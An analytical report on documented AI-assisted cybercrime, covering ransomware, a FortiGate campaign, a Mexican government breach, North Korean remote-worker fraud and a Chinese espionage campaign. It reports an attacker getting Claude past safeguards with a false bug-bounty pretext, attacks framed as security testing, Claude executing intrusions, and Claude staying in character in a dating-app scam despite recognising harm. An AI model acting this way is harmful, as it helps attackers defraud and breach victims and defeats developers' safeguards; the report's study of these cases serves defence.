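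Buyers of ransomware never needed to know how to write it. OpenAI had already mentioned in 2023 that low-level actors buy their tools. GTG-5004 is unusual because the supplier seems to have lacked the skill too. By 2026, criminals could also buy services with a language model built in. One such service, EvilTokens, uses models to read stolen email and draft fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), EvilTokens customers need no knowledge of AI, because the seller has already chosen the models and dealt with their restrictions.

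### FunkSec and its doubtful victims

An earlier case comes from a security company that had no AI model of its own to defend or promote. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (January 2025) examines a ransomware group of the same name that appeared in late 2024. The group listed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month. It asked for unusually small ransoms, sometimes only $10,000, and sold stolen data cheaply.

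Check Point Research doubted FunkSec's victim count because many of the files the group published had already appeared in leaks by hacktivists, who break into systems for political reasons. Outsiders often measure ransomware groups by the claims on the groups' own websites, so FunkSec could lead the December ranking without having broken into many networks. Check Point Research gives no number of confirmed victims.

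The members' inexperience is easier to establish. One of them asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Another posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria and left them up after an associate pointed out the mistake. The ransomware was also clumsy and ran the same routines repeatedly for no apparent reason.

The evidence of AI use is mostly stylistic. Comments in FunkSec's code were in perfect English, although the group's members wrote very basic English elsewhere, and new versions of the ransomware appeared only days apart. The group had also released a chatbot for malicious work and had itself linked the ransomware to AI. Check Point Research judged AI assistance likely but did not identify the model that wrote the code, so the case can't show that any particular developer's threat model was inadequate.

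Even so, the program could encrypt files well enough, and when the group announced version 1.5, only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal recognised it. FunkSec makes Anthropic's account of GTG-5004 more believable, because another author who seems inexperienced produced usable ransomware, apparently with a model's help. But a criminal must get into a victim's network before encrypting anything there, and neither case contains good evidence about that step.

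### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a low-skilled attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate devices are firewalls, made by Fortinet, that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the operation to a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money. Amazon's security staff could study the attacker in detail because the attacker had left attack plans, stolen configurations and source code on a publicly accessible server.

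The owners of the FortiGate devices had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and the attacker's software tried common passwords until some worked. As far as AWS could see, the attacker did not exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software. Each device held more passwords and a description of the network behind it, which the attacker used to get further into that network.

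The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name. The main one wrote tools and drew up attack plans that included estimated success rates and times. The attacker consulted the other when stuck inside a network, and once gave it the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach machines that were still inaccessible. AWS thought the number and variety of custom tools would normally indicate a well-funded development team.

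The attacker stole complete login databases from several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which is a common step before ransomware, though AWS reports no ransomware in this campaign. The figure of 600 overstates the number of victims, because some organisations owned several of the devices. AWS does not say how many internal networks the attacker took over.

The attacker's notes also record many failed attempts. Targets had installed security updates, closed the connections the attacker needed or run versions of Windows that a known flaw did not affect. The attacker noted that one confirmed victim's most important systems were "well-protected". The commands in the AI-written plans were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed, and usually moved on to an easier target. AWS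 rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium.

It is hard to know how many of the 600 break-ins required AI. Criminals guessed passwords with automated programs long before language models existed, and a beginner could have downloaded such a program. The models probably helped more after the break-ins, when the attacker had hundreds of configuration files to sort and unfamiliar networks to explore. AWS believes an operation of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. That seems plausible for the whole operation, but less so for the password guessing that led to the 600 break-ins.

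### The Mexican government breach

During the FortiGate campaign, someone was using Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that had come across the attacker's conversations with Claude online. According to Gambit, the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data from bodies including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments.

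The stolen material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the records must include duplicates, companies, dead people or some mixture of these, although some news reports treat them as 195 million people.

According to Check Point Research's account of the recovered files, the operation ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine agencies. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, about five per prompt. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) reports that Claude produced and ran about 75 percent of the remote activity. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, which the attacker fed back to Claude.

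These facts are better supported than those of GTG-2002. An Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 of the recovered items. But Gambit has a commercial interest in the story, and it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Some alleged victims also dispute the extent of the breach. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems.

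OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. This seems to conflict with the 2,597 completed reports, but OpenAI may have been describing only the attempts it recognised as misuse. A request to summarise a server's contents looks much more like office work than a request to break into the server does.

Claude recognised the danger at first. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which organisations reward people for reporting flaws, but also wanted to erase the traces of the work. Claude objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions", according to a transcript that Gambit gave to reporters. The attacker changed approach, and Claude then cooperated, though it continued to refuse some requests. Live Science reports that it took 40 minutes to get past the safeguards.

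None of these accounts rates the attacker's general skill, so the attacker may not have been a novice. Dividing the work between two models took some planning, but the attacker also asked Claude where else to find government identities, which suggests a vague idea of the target. The number of attackers is also uncertain, since Live Science describes a small group and Check Point Research describes a single operator.

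The clearest evidence about skill comes from the water utility that serves Monterrey. In January 2026, the attacker, who had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial equipment, had Claude survey the utility's office network from inside. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server that linked this network to the systems that run the water supply. Claude identified the server as important without any background information on such systems, then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords.

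Claude then ran an automated login attempt with those passwords, which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems. It also found nothing new in the techniques, most of which are publicly documented. But Claude wrote, tested and corrected tools within hours, which Dragos would have expected to take days or weeks.

Elsewhere, unpatched software, poor handling of passwords and badly separated networks were enough to let the attacker in, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican* (2026). The attacker also built a system that forged tax certificates from live government data. The forgeries looked genuine to a person, but their digital signatures were invalid, so a computer check would have exposed them.

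### What the models supplied and what they did not

Among these cases, the Monterrey intrusion is the best counterexample to the assumption that attackers are limited by their own skill. The attacker apparently knew nothing about industrial control systems, and Claude supplied enough knowledge to find such a system, see why it mattered and look for a way in. GTG-5004 would be a second counterexample if the ransomware worked as advertised.

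The FortiGate campaign mostly supports the assumption. Even with two AI services, the attacker could not get through competent defences or recover when a plan went wrong, and each break-in was as simple as one would expect from someone of modest ability. But the assumption does not account for scale. Simple break-ins can do a lot of damage when one person can attempt them all over the world. Unskilled people could already do harm with tools they bought, but they depended on what somebody else had chosen to build, whereas the FortiGate attacker could have a new tool written for each task.

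Repeated attempts can also make up for some lack of skill. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The attackers failed several times to copy the database of user accounts, but kept revising their scripts and eventually succeeded. Unit 42 attributes the revisions to a language model, partly because the attackers' server hosted a chat program for such models. People also revise scripts without AI, so this attribution is uncertain. If it is right, a model can help attackers with some of the failures that made the FortiGate attacker give up, at least where the defences leave another way through.

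Good defences stopped these attackers more reliably than their lack of expertise did. OpenAI's 2025 definition of a High cyber model includes automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The FortiGate attacker failed against roughly that kind of target, so the campaign gives no reason to think that the models involved met that part of the definition. Google's threshold for cheap attacks on weakly defended organisations fit the campaign much better, but Google had dropped it less than four months before the break-ins began.

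All these attackers look careless, partly because of how researchers found them. Check Point Research observes that the attackers' own lapses or monitoring by AI companies exposed every operation in its 2026 digest, and that the victims' defences exposed none. Amazon, Gambit and Unit 42 learned much of what they know from material that attackers had left exposed. An attacker with equally little technical knowledge but better habits would have been much harder to find. So would a skilled attacker using the same models, who might also have succeeded where the FortiGate attacker failed. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how well strong defences hold against AI-assisted attackers in general.

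### Measuring what a novice gains

Developers' cyber tests, such as OpenAI's on models that rarely refuse, are mostly designed to measure the most a model can do. They are much less informative about a beginner with an ordinary subscription, who has to get past refusals, ask useful questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

A test of a model's peak ability can overestimate what a beginner will achieve with it, because the testers supply expertise that the beginner lacks. It can also underestimate the beginner, because a model that scores low after failing every attempt to break into a hardened system may still be excellent at the ordinary steps where beginners get stuck.

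An invented example shows how much those steps matter. An intrusion has six steps, and all of them must succeed. A novice working alone has a 90 percent chance at each of four steps but only a 10 percent chance at the other two, writing a script and making sense of an unfamiliar network. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the intrusion is

0.9⁴ × 0.1² ≈ 0.7%.

An ordinary model raises the chance at the two difficult steps to 80 percent, and the result becomes

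0.9⁴ × 0.8² ≈ 42%.

The novice is now about 64 times as likely to succeed, although the model has done nothing that an expert would find hard. Against a well-defended target, where one of those two steps succeeds only 5 percent of the time even with the model's help, the novice's chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.8 × 0.05, or less than 3 percent. A test that used only the well-defended target would make the model look nearly harmless.

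Novice-uplift studies directly measure how much a model helps people without hacking experience. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and both groups attempt the same tasks on a practice network. The difference in their results estimates the uplift. Researchers can also record which steps the model helped with, how much time it saved and how often participants followed bad advice. Adding a third group that uses a version of the model without safeguards would show how much protection the refusals give.

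A study of the skill assumption would also need to test experienced hackers with and without the model. If novices with the model came close to the experts, an attacker's own skill would no longer be much of a limit. But if the model helped experts as much as novices, everyone would become more dangerous and skill would matter as much as before. The criminal cases can't show which is true, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without AI.

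Volunteers in such studies may give up after an afternoon, whereas the FortiGate attacker kept going for more than five weeks. That attacker could also abandon any difficult network and try another, so a study that assigned everyone a single target would miss much of the danger. Researchers could instead offer many practice networks, some well defended and some not, and count how many each participant broke into. But these experiments cannot measure how many people would turn to crime because it had become easier.

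## North Korean remote workers who do their jobs with language models

Unlike the attackers in the FortiGate and Mexican cases, who had to break into networks, North Korean remote workers have network access from their first day because a company has hired them and sent them a laptop. Fortune describes thousands of men trained in information technology who take well-paid remote jobs in the United States and other rich countries under false names, in breach of international sanctions. The North Korean government keeps most of their salaries. By 2025, workers were using language models and other AI tools to get the jobs and to do them.

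### How the scheme worked before chatbots

To pass as an American, a worker needs a believable identity, a US address and an internet connection that seems to come from that address. Helpers in the United States supply much of this. The US Justice Department explained in June 2025 that the employer sends a laptop to the helper's home, where the helper attaches a device that lets the worker operate the laptop from abroad. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. Some helpers also set up front companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers look legitimate and collect their pay.

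Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two New Jersey men, took part in one such operation from about 2021 to October 2024. With their partners, they used the identities of more than 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 US companies, many in the Fortune 500. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other helpers, who together hosted hundreds of company computers. One worker's access exposed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor. Both men pleaded guilty. A federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026).

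The operation brought in more than $5 million and cost the employers at least another $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. The revenue averaged about $50,000 for each of the 100 employers, less than many American programmers earn in a year, so many of the jobs were probably short or badly paid. The helpers' share was nearly $700,000.

Other cases are similar. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to workers who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that he was sentenced to five years in prison and forfeited more than $1.4 million. The department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* describes charges against two alleged workers and three helpers, one Mexican and two American. Prosecutors rarely catch the workers. Eight of the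 people indicted with the Wangs were still at large in April 2026. The Justice Department runs a programme aimed specifically at helpers inside the United States.

Estimates of the regime's total income from these workers are hard to reconcile. A US government advisory from May 2022 put it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with individual workers earning up to $300,000 annually. But Fortune cites an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, which is at most $200 million a year. The business is large even by the lower estimate, and the advisory appeared six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

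### Inventing an applicant

In the same August 2025 report that disclosed GTG-2002, Anthropic divided the workers' use of Claude into four stages. In the first stage, workers created a false identity, asking Claude for career histories, lists of past projects and the cultural knowledge that someone from the claimed country would have.

As with GTG-2002, Anthropic published simulated requests instead of the real ones. In one, the user asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science. In another, the user says the applicant has a master's degree from that university and asks for a summary of the applicant's experience in simple English, without wording typical of AI. In others, the user asks for an example of an Australian phone number or which country a Sydney university is in.

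The workers also need pictures for their false identities. Microsoft found workers using face-swapping tools to make profile pictures match false documents, according to the security company SOCRadar. Two of the résumés that Microsoft published used altered versions of the same picture. Security Alliance, which monitored several workers, also saw them altering photographs of themselves with AI. Workers can alter pictures with image software, so the developer of a language model may see only the text they produce for a false identity.

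North Korean workers who use AI still rely on stolen or borrowed identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice from October, describes workers paying Americans for the use of their social media and professional networking accounts. These accounts often hold years of genuine activity, which a model can't add to a new account even though it can write a convincing career history in a minute.

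### Applying and interviewing

In the second stage, workers had Claude tailor résumés to job descriptions, write cover letters and prepare answers to interview questions. They also used it during live coding tests, which employers set to see what an applicant can do alone.

ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* reports that workers tracked by the security company Recorded Future invented at least 22 personas, and that fake workers sent up to 60 applications a day. That volume suggests automation but does not prove it, since the FBI has seen workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible.

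Evidence of AI in video interviews is somewhat stronger. The FBI (2025) warned in January that workers were hiding their identities with face-swapping technology. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike judged it "very likely" that workers used deepfakes, which replace a person's face in live video. CrowdStrike had seen workers searching for face-swapping programs and paying for deepfake subscriptions. It thought the tools could plausibly let one worker interview for the same job several times as different people, but it was not counting actual cases. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reported that Nisos, an investigations firm, had infiltrated a group of workers that used a laptop farm in the United States and AI in interviews.

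By October 2026, workers were also paying Americans to appear on camera for them. A stand-in is expensive and might talk to the police, but has a real face and a native accent. Deepfakes seem to be one of several options at this stage.

### Doing the job

In The World's *How North Korean agents infiltrated the Canadian government as its workers* (2026), two journalists from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation explain that each North Korean worker is responsible for getting a job and then doing it. They believe that up to four North Koreans worked for the government of British Columbia under contract, some for as long as two years. The province would not discuss the findings and at first had no record of the workers. Nobody has reported whether these workers used AI, but they would probably have needed to do acceptable work to keep a technical job for two years.

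Anthropic published a breakdown of the workers' activity on its platform. Frontend development, building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61 percent. Another 26 percent was general programming and scripting, 10 percent was interview preparation, and 3 percent was backend development, the work on servers and databases. Anthropic also estimated that about 80 percent of the use was consistent with holding a job.

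The three kinds of programming add up to 90 percent, so about a tenth of all activity was apparently programming for some purpose other than a current job, perhaps sample projects or employers' tests. None of the four categories covers emails or chat messages, although Anthropic writes that the workers relied on Claude for both. Anthropic does not explain whether the percentages count messages, conversations or something else. "Consistent with" is also a weak phrase, since someone practising for a job would make much the same requests as someone who had one. The breakdown is good evidence that most of the use was everyday programming, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

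Two other companies reached similar conclusions from different evidence. In *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), Okta, which sells login software, examines the online services used by people whom US authorities and other trusted parties had identified as North Korean agents. It found that these workers used generative AI to create personas, get through the hiring process and keep several jobs at once. CrowdStrike found such workers using chatbots to write emails and answer colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service, partly so that they could hold several jobs. So, unlike in the GTG-2002 case, the basic facts do not depend on one AI company's word.

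### What extra jobs are worth

Anthropic's fourth stage is revenue, where it wrote that each worker could "likely" hold several positions at once that would have been impossible without AI. Nobody has published the number of jobs per worker before and after chatbots, so the figures in the following example are invented, except for the government's share. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 percent of what the workers earn, and the example uses 85 percent.

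Yearly revenue is the number of workers times the jobs each one holds times the yearly pay per job. In the middle and last columns, AI lets each worker hold twice as many jobs, but in the last column the helpers can host only 200 laptops.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | With AI, but only 200 laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs per worker | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Jobs in total | 150 | 300 | 200 |
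| Yearly pay per job | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $12 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| State's share at 85% | $10.2 million | $20.4 million | $13.6 million |

Doubling the jobs doubles the revenue only if the workers have enough identities and laptops and keep each job as long as before. Each new job needs another identity that passes the checks and usually another laptop in somebody's home, and a language model provides neither. With a limit of 200 laptops, two thirds of the gain disappears. All of the gain would disappear if overworked employees lost each job after six months because of poor performance and needed another six to replace it.

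In the middle column, the average worker brings in $240,000 a year, less than the $300,000 that some workers reportedly earned before ChatGPT existed. Those earlier workers must have had several jobs at once or a few very well-paid ones, which casts doubt on the word "impossible". It seems more likely that AI helps an average worker get closer to what the best ones were already earning.

Laptop hosting appears to be a real constraint, because workers have had to change how they organise it. The FBI says they now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that a single raid does less damage. US searches fit this pattern. In October 2024, agents in the Wang case recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices from eight locations, or about nine per location. In June 2025, they seized about 137 laptops from 21 premises, or between six and seven each. In a later operation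 in Texas, they took about 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 sites, or fewer than five each, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). The counts are only roughly comparable, because they include different equipment and some of the sites were only suspected farms.

All these sums are far below the severe-harm floor, unless one also counts the nuclear weapons that the wages help to pay for.

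### Requests that look like ordinary work

The assumption that a single request will reveal harmful intent fails almost completely here. A North Korean worker who asks Claude to explain the code of a settings page is making the same request an honest programmer would, and the correct answer is the same. The fraud is in lying to the employer, who is not part of the conversation. Attackers in the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 had to split their tasks so that each looked legitimate, but these workers did not, because nearly all their tasks were legitimate.

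Requests that help invent the applicant are the main exception. Someone who claims to have studied in Sydney but asks which country the university is in looks suspicious, and so does someone who asks for an example of a local phone number. A reviewer who saw several such requests from one account would have good reason to look further. But each request has an innocent explanation on its own, and a worker could make them through a separate account, or another company's model, from the one used for the job.

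Workers also increasingly subcontract their jobs. According to the FBI, they hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary. A freelancer who uses a language model may not know that North Korea is involved, in which case even perfect knowledge of the user's intentions would not reveal the scheme.

A newer fraud case shows the same difficulty outside North Korea. The one case in the scams section of Anthropic's September 2026 report is GTG-15001, a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones, who paid to keep messaging once they had used up their quota. The studio advertised the service as entirely human. It mixed in about one real person for every three invented ones, mainly to handle video calls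 and other checks that would have exposed the invented ones.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, no conversation showed the deception or the charges. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users described serious illness or acute distress. It stayed in character anyway, so better recognition alone would not have protected those users.

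In the same report, Anthropic described a Russian buyer of restricted goods whose requests had seemed "individually mundane". The report's fraud cases do not include North Korean workers. Anthropic chose cases for being notable and new, and by 2026 the workers were neither, so their omission is not a sign that they had stopped using Claude.

### Why a capability test would not have helped

The hardest-step assumption does not fit the worker scheme either, because no part of the scheme is technically hard. The workers use models to write web pages, fix small errors and answer colleagues politely, all of which developers want their models to do well. A test of whether a model can find unknown software flaws would not measure how useful it is to these workers.

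Tests of ordinary programming, which Anthropic already ran in 2025, would come closer. But a high score could not have distinguished a model useful to impostors from one useful to everyone else, and it would not have made sense to hold back a model because it was good at web design. The frameworks had no threshold for this scheme, and it is hard to think of one that would have worked.

Even so, the published threat models should have included the scheme. In May 2024, the FBI listed AI models among the web services that American helpers were buying for North Korean workers. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their frameworks about a year later without adding the scheme. A developer that had described it might have concluded that the useful defence was to know who its customers were, and might have started sharing information about them earlier.

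### How Anthropic found the accounts

Anthropic started from public reporting on the scheme and found more accounts by exchanging information privately with other organisations. The content of the workers' requests does not seem to have led Anthropic to them. The company then banned the accounts and improved its tools for comparing activity on its platform with indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that investigators have connected to an attacker.

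This method seems to have worked in a related case without any content to examine. In a North Korean campaign called Contagious Interview, attackers pose as employers, offer jobs to software developers and send them coding tests with malware hidden inside. On 22 October 2024, someone from the campaign created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated system banned two of them immediately, and the user abandoned the other two. None of the four had sent a request. They were presumably detected because they had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported as North Korean.

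Anthropic thinks the attackers may have wanted Claude's help with malware and more convincing coding tests. They carried on without it, later developing new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromising more than 140 victims. A ban like this takes away one tool, but another company's model may work just as well.

Such traces are useful because North Korean workers are a tiny share of the people who use a model for programming. Suppose that 500 of a company's million programming customers are North Korean workers (these figures are again invented). A filter that scans conversations catches 90 percent of the workers but also flags 1 percent of the honest customers. It produces 450 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flagged customer in twenty is a worker. A check against known North Korean internet addresses may catch only 30 percent of the workers, but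 if it wrongly flags one honest customer in 100,000, it produces 150 correct flags and about ten false ones. The company can reasonably act on the second list, although it misses 350 workers.

The FBI warns employers that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean worker, and that strict controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and qualified applicants. It recommends combining many signs that may each be innocent on their own, such as remote-control software on a company laptop or bank details that change unusually often. The Korea Times reported on a video that circulated in April 2026, in which an interviewer tried a more direct test and asked a suspected North Korean applicant to insult Kim Jong Un. The applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call.

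Identity checks can also fail. The FBI (2025) repeated in July 2025 that helpers assist with buying AI models for the workers. If a helper opens the account, the name and payment details can belong to a real American who agreed to the arrangement. The assumption that attackers use their own accounts is then wrong, even if no one stole an identity or an account. A stolen identity or a rented internet connection would mislead the developer just as it misleads the employer.

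### Could the workers manage without AI?

Anthropic reported that the workers showed "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". They did not appear able to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude. If this is right, a model can enable someone with little training to work as an acceptable programmer, as well as making trained impostors faster. That would be strong evidence against the skill assumption.

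The simulated requests give the claim some support. One user asks what a line of code means, though it gives a program a database's address and password in a standard way that most working programmers would recognise. Another asks how to check whether a common programming language is installed. Other examples are weaker evidence, because a competent North Korean programmer might well not know how to use Outlook or what a colleague means by the first picnic of the season. Anthropic wrote all of these examples itself, so they show what kind of question the workers asked but not how often.

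The accounts are also a selected group. Anthropic could study only workers who used Claude, and it had found many of them because somebody had already exposed them publicly. The group would therefore exclude workers who used another model, needed little help, or hid better. Anthropic also saw only the questions these workers asked, not the work they did without asking. People generally consult a model about what they do not know, so a record of their questions will make them look less capable than they are.

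The scheme's earlier success shows that at least some workers had real skill. According to an indictment in Georgia, a North Korean, Kim Kwang Jin, used a stolen identity to get a job at a blockchain company in Atlanta in about December 2020. In March 2022 he allegedly altered the source code of two of his employer's smart contracts, programs that move digital money automatically, and stole about $740,000. A colleague hired by a Serbian company under a false name had allegedly taken $175,000 the month before. That company had trusted him enough to hire another North Korean on his recommendation. All of this allegedly happened before ChatGPT existed, and the defendants remain at large.

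Anthropic argues that the regime used to train earlier workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, that this "likely created a bottleneck", and that AI has removed it. That may be happening, but Anthropic reports nothing about the education of the people behind the accounts. They could be new recruits with little training, or trained programmers working in an unfamiliar language for several employers at once. The alert that 11 countries issued in July 2026 still described a network of skilled workers, and three months later the FBI wrote that North Korea was devoting "nationwide technical talent" to the scheme.

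Okta and CrowdStrike both describe workers using AI to keep up with several jobs, which suggests that it saves them time more than it replaces skill. Hiring freelancers fits either explanation, since a worker may lack the skill for a task or the time to do it.

If AI has replaced training, the number of workers should have grown, and newer workers should struggle without a model, for example in a supervised coding test. If AI mainly saves time, the number of jobs per worker should have grown instead. No one has published figures for either. Anthropic's claim is credible for some of the accounts it saw but unproven for the workforce as a whole. Anthropic has also not reported what happened to the workers' jobs after it banned them. Even that would be a fair test only if they had not moved to another model.

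## The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025

A Chinese espionage group used Claude to carry out break-ins, whereas the North Korean workers had used it for ordinary job tasks. The group's members mainly chose the targets and approved each new stage. Anthropic disclosed this campaign, GTG-1002, on 13 November 2025. It had detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it found them. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

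The attackers breached four organisations, about 13 percent of the targets, according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*. VentureBeat is a shaky source for such details, because it quotes Anthropic's report as saying that such campaigns used to take "10-15 skilled operators", a phrase that isn't in the report. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is more careful about the human role but confuses targets with victims, saying that 30 or more organisations were breached.

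At a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025, recorded in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyber attack "against our country". In his testimony, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of the companies may well be American, but neither his testimony nor Anthropic's report gives a number.

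### How the operation worked

The group wrote a program that ran most of each attack. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude and used the results to set the next jobs. The instances could operate other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Most of the tools were free programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers falsely presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

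Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the target and started the program |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it would work | Approved the actual break-in |
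| Login details and lateral movement | Collected passwords and certificates, and tested where they worked | Reviewed the login details and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded the stolen logins, the systems and the progress of the attack | Nothing reported |

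The records from the last phase let operators hand an attack over to one another or resume it after a break. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams, which would stay in the victims' networks for longer.

The report is inconsistent about who coordinated the attacks. It calls Claude an "orchestration system" that split attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude. A paragraph later, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If Claude split up the attacks, it did much of the planning, but if the surrounding program managed the phases, the group's programmers had already done that part of the planning when they wrote it. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the system. The report leaves this unclear, which is unfortunate because Anthropic called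 the campaign "AI-orchestrated".

The number of approvals is also uncertain. According to one passage, people had to authorise any use of stolen logins to move through a network, but according to another, they had to do so only for particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic's summary post estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", apparently meaning per target. If all 30 targets had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions, but most of the attempts failed, so the real number must be lower.

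### The evidence for a Chinese group

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham gave Congress three reasons: the network the group used to hide its connections to Claude contained technical evidence of its origin, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators worked Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the group did not work at weekends, and that he could not share all the evidence.

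Office hours are weak evidence on their own, since a group could fake them and several countries share China's time zone. The hidden network is probably better evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, is slightly more cautious than Anthropic and writes of a "likely China nexus". Its entry is not independent confirmation, because it cites Anthropic's report for every technique it lists.

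If most of the activity fell between nine and six, as Klein said, the operation seems to have depended on people being at their desks. A system that needed no supervision could have kept working through lunch and overnight. Claude may have continued some jobs while the operators were away.

Some commentators wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American product whose maker was watching for misuse. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide by spreading the work over many accounts and disguising where their traffic came from. Graham said they used American models because those were the best available. He credited this to US limits on China's access to advanced chips, which Anthropic wants to keep, but his explanation is plausible without that argument.

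Chinese groups had also not been deterred from using Claude before. *FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks split into harmless-looking requests, lists a nine-month campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which a Chinese actor used Claude against Vietnamese infrastructure. The campaign must have begun by November 2024, so Anthropic had good reason to expect Chinese espionage on its platform, but it was less prepared for the degree of automation.

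### What "80 to 90 percent" could mean

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic has defined "work" inconsistently. According to the report, Claude carried out that share of the "tactical" work, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The summary post omits "tactical" and attributes 80 to 90 percent of the campaign to Claude. Graham applied the figure to tasks in his written testimony and to work that people previously had to do in his spoken testimony.

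The report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. The human share is the time people spent divided by the combined time people and Claude spent. It is lowest with the shortest human time and the longest Claude time, and highest with the reverse.

| Example | Claude | People | Human share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% to 14% |
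| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% to 14% |

The midpoints of the ranges give a human share of about 4 percent for the break-in and 5 percent for the database, well below the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic states. The shares reach Anthropic's range only if the people were slow and Claude was fast.

They need not contradict each other. The examples leave out choosing the targets, keeping the program running and any checking that people did at other times. Running time is also a poor measure of labour. A three-hour network scan takes about as long when a person starts it, and that person can do something else in the meantime. Claude probably spent some of its hours waiting for tools.

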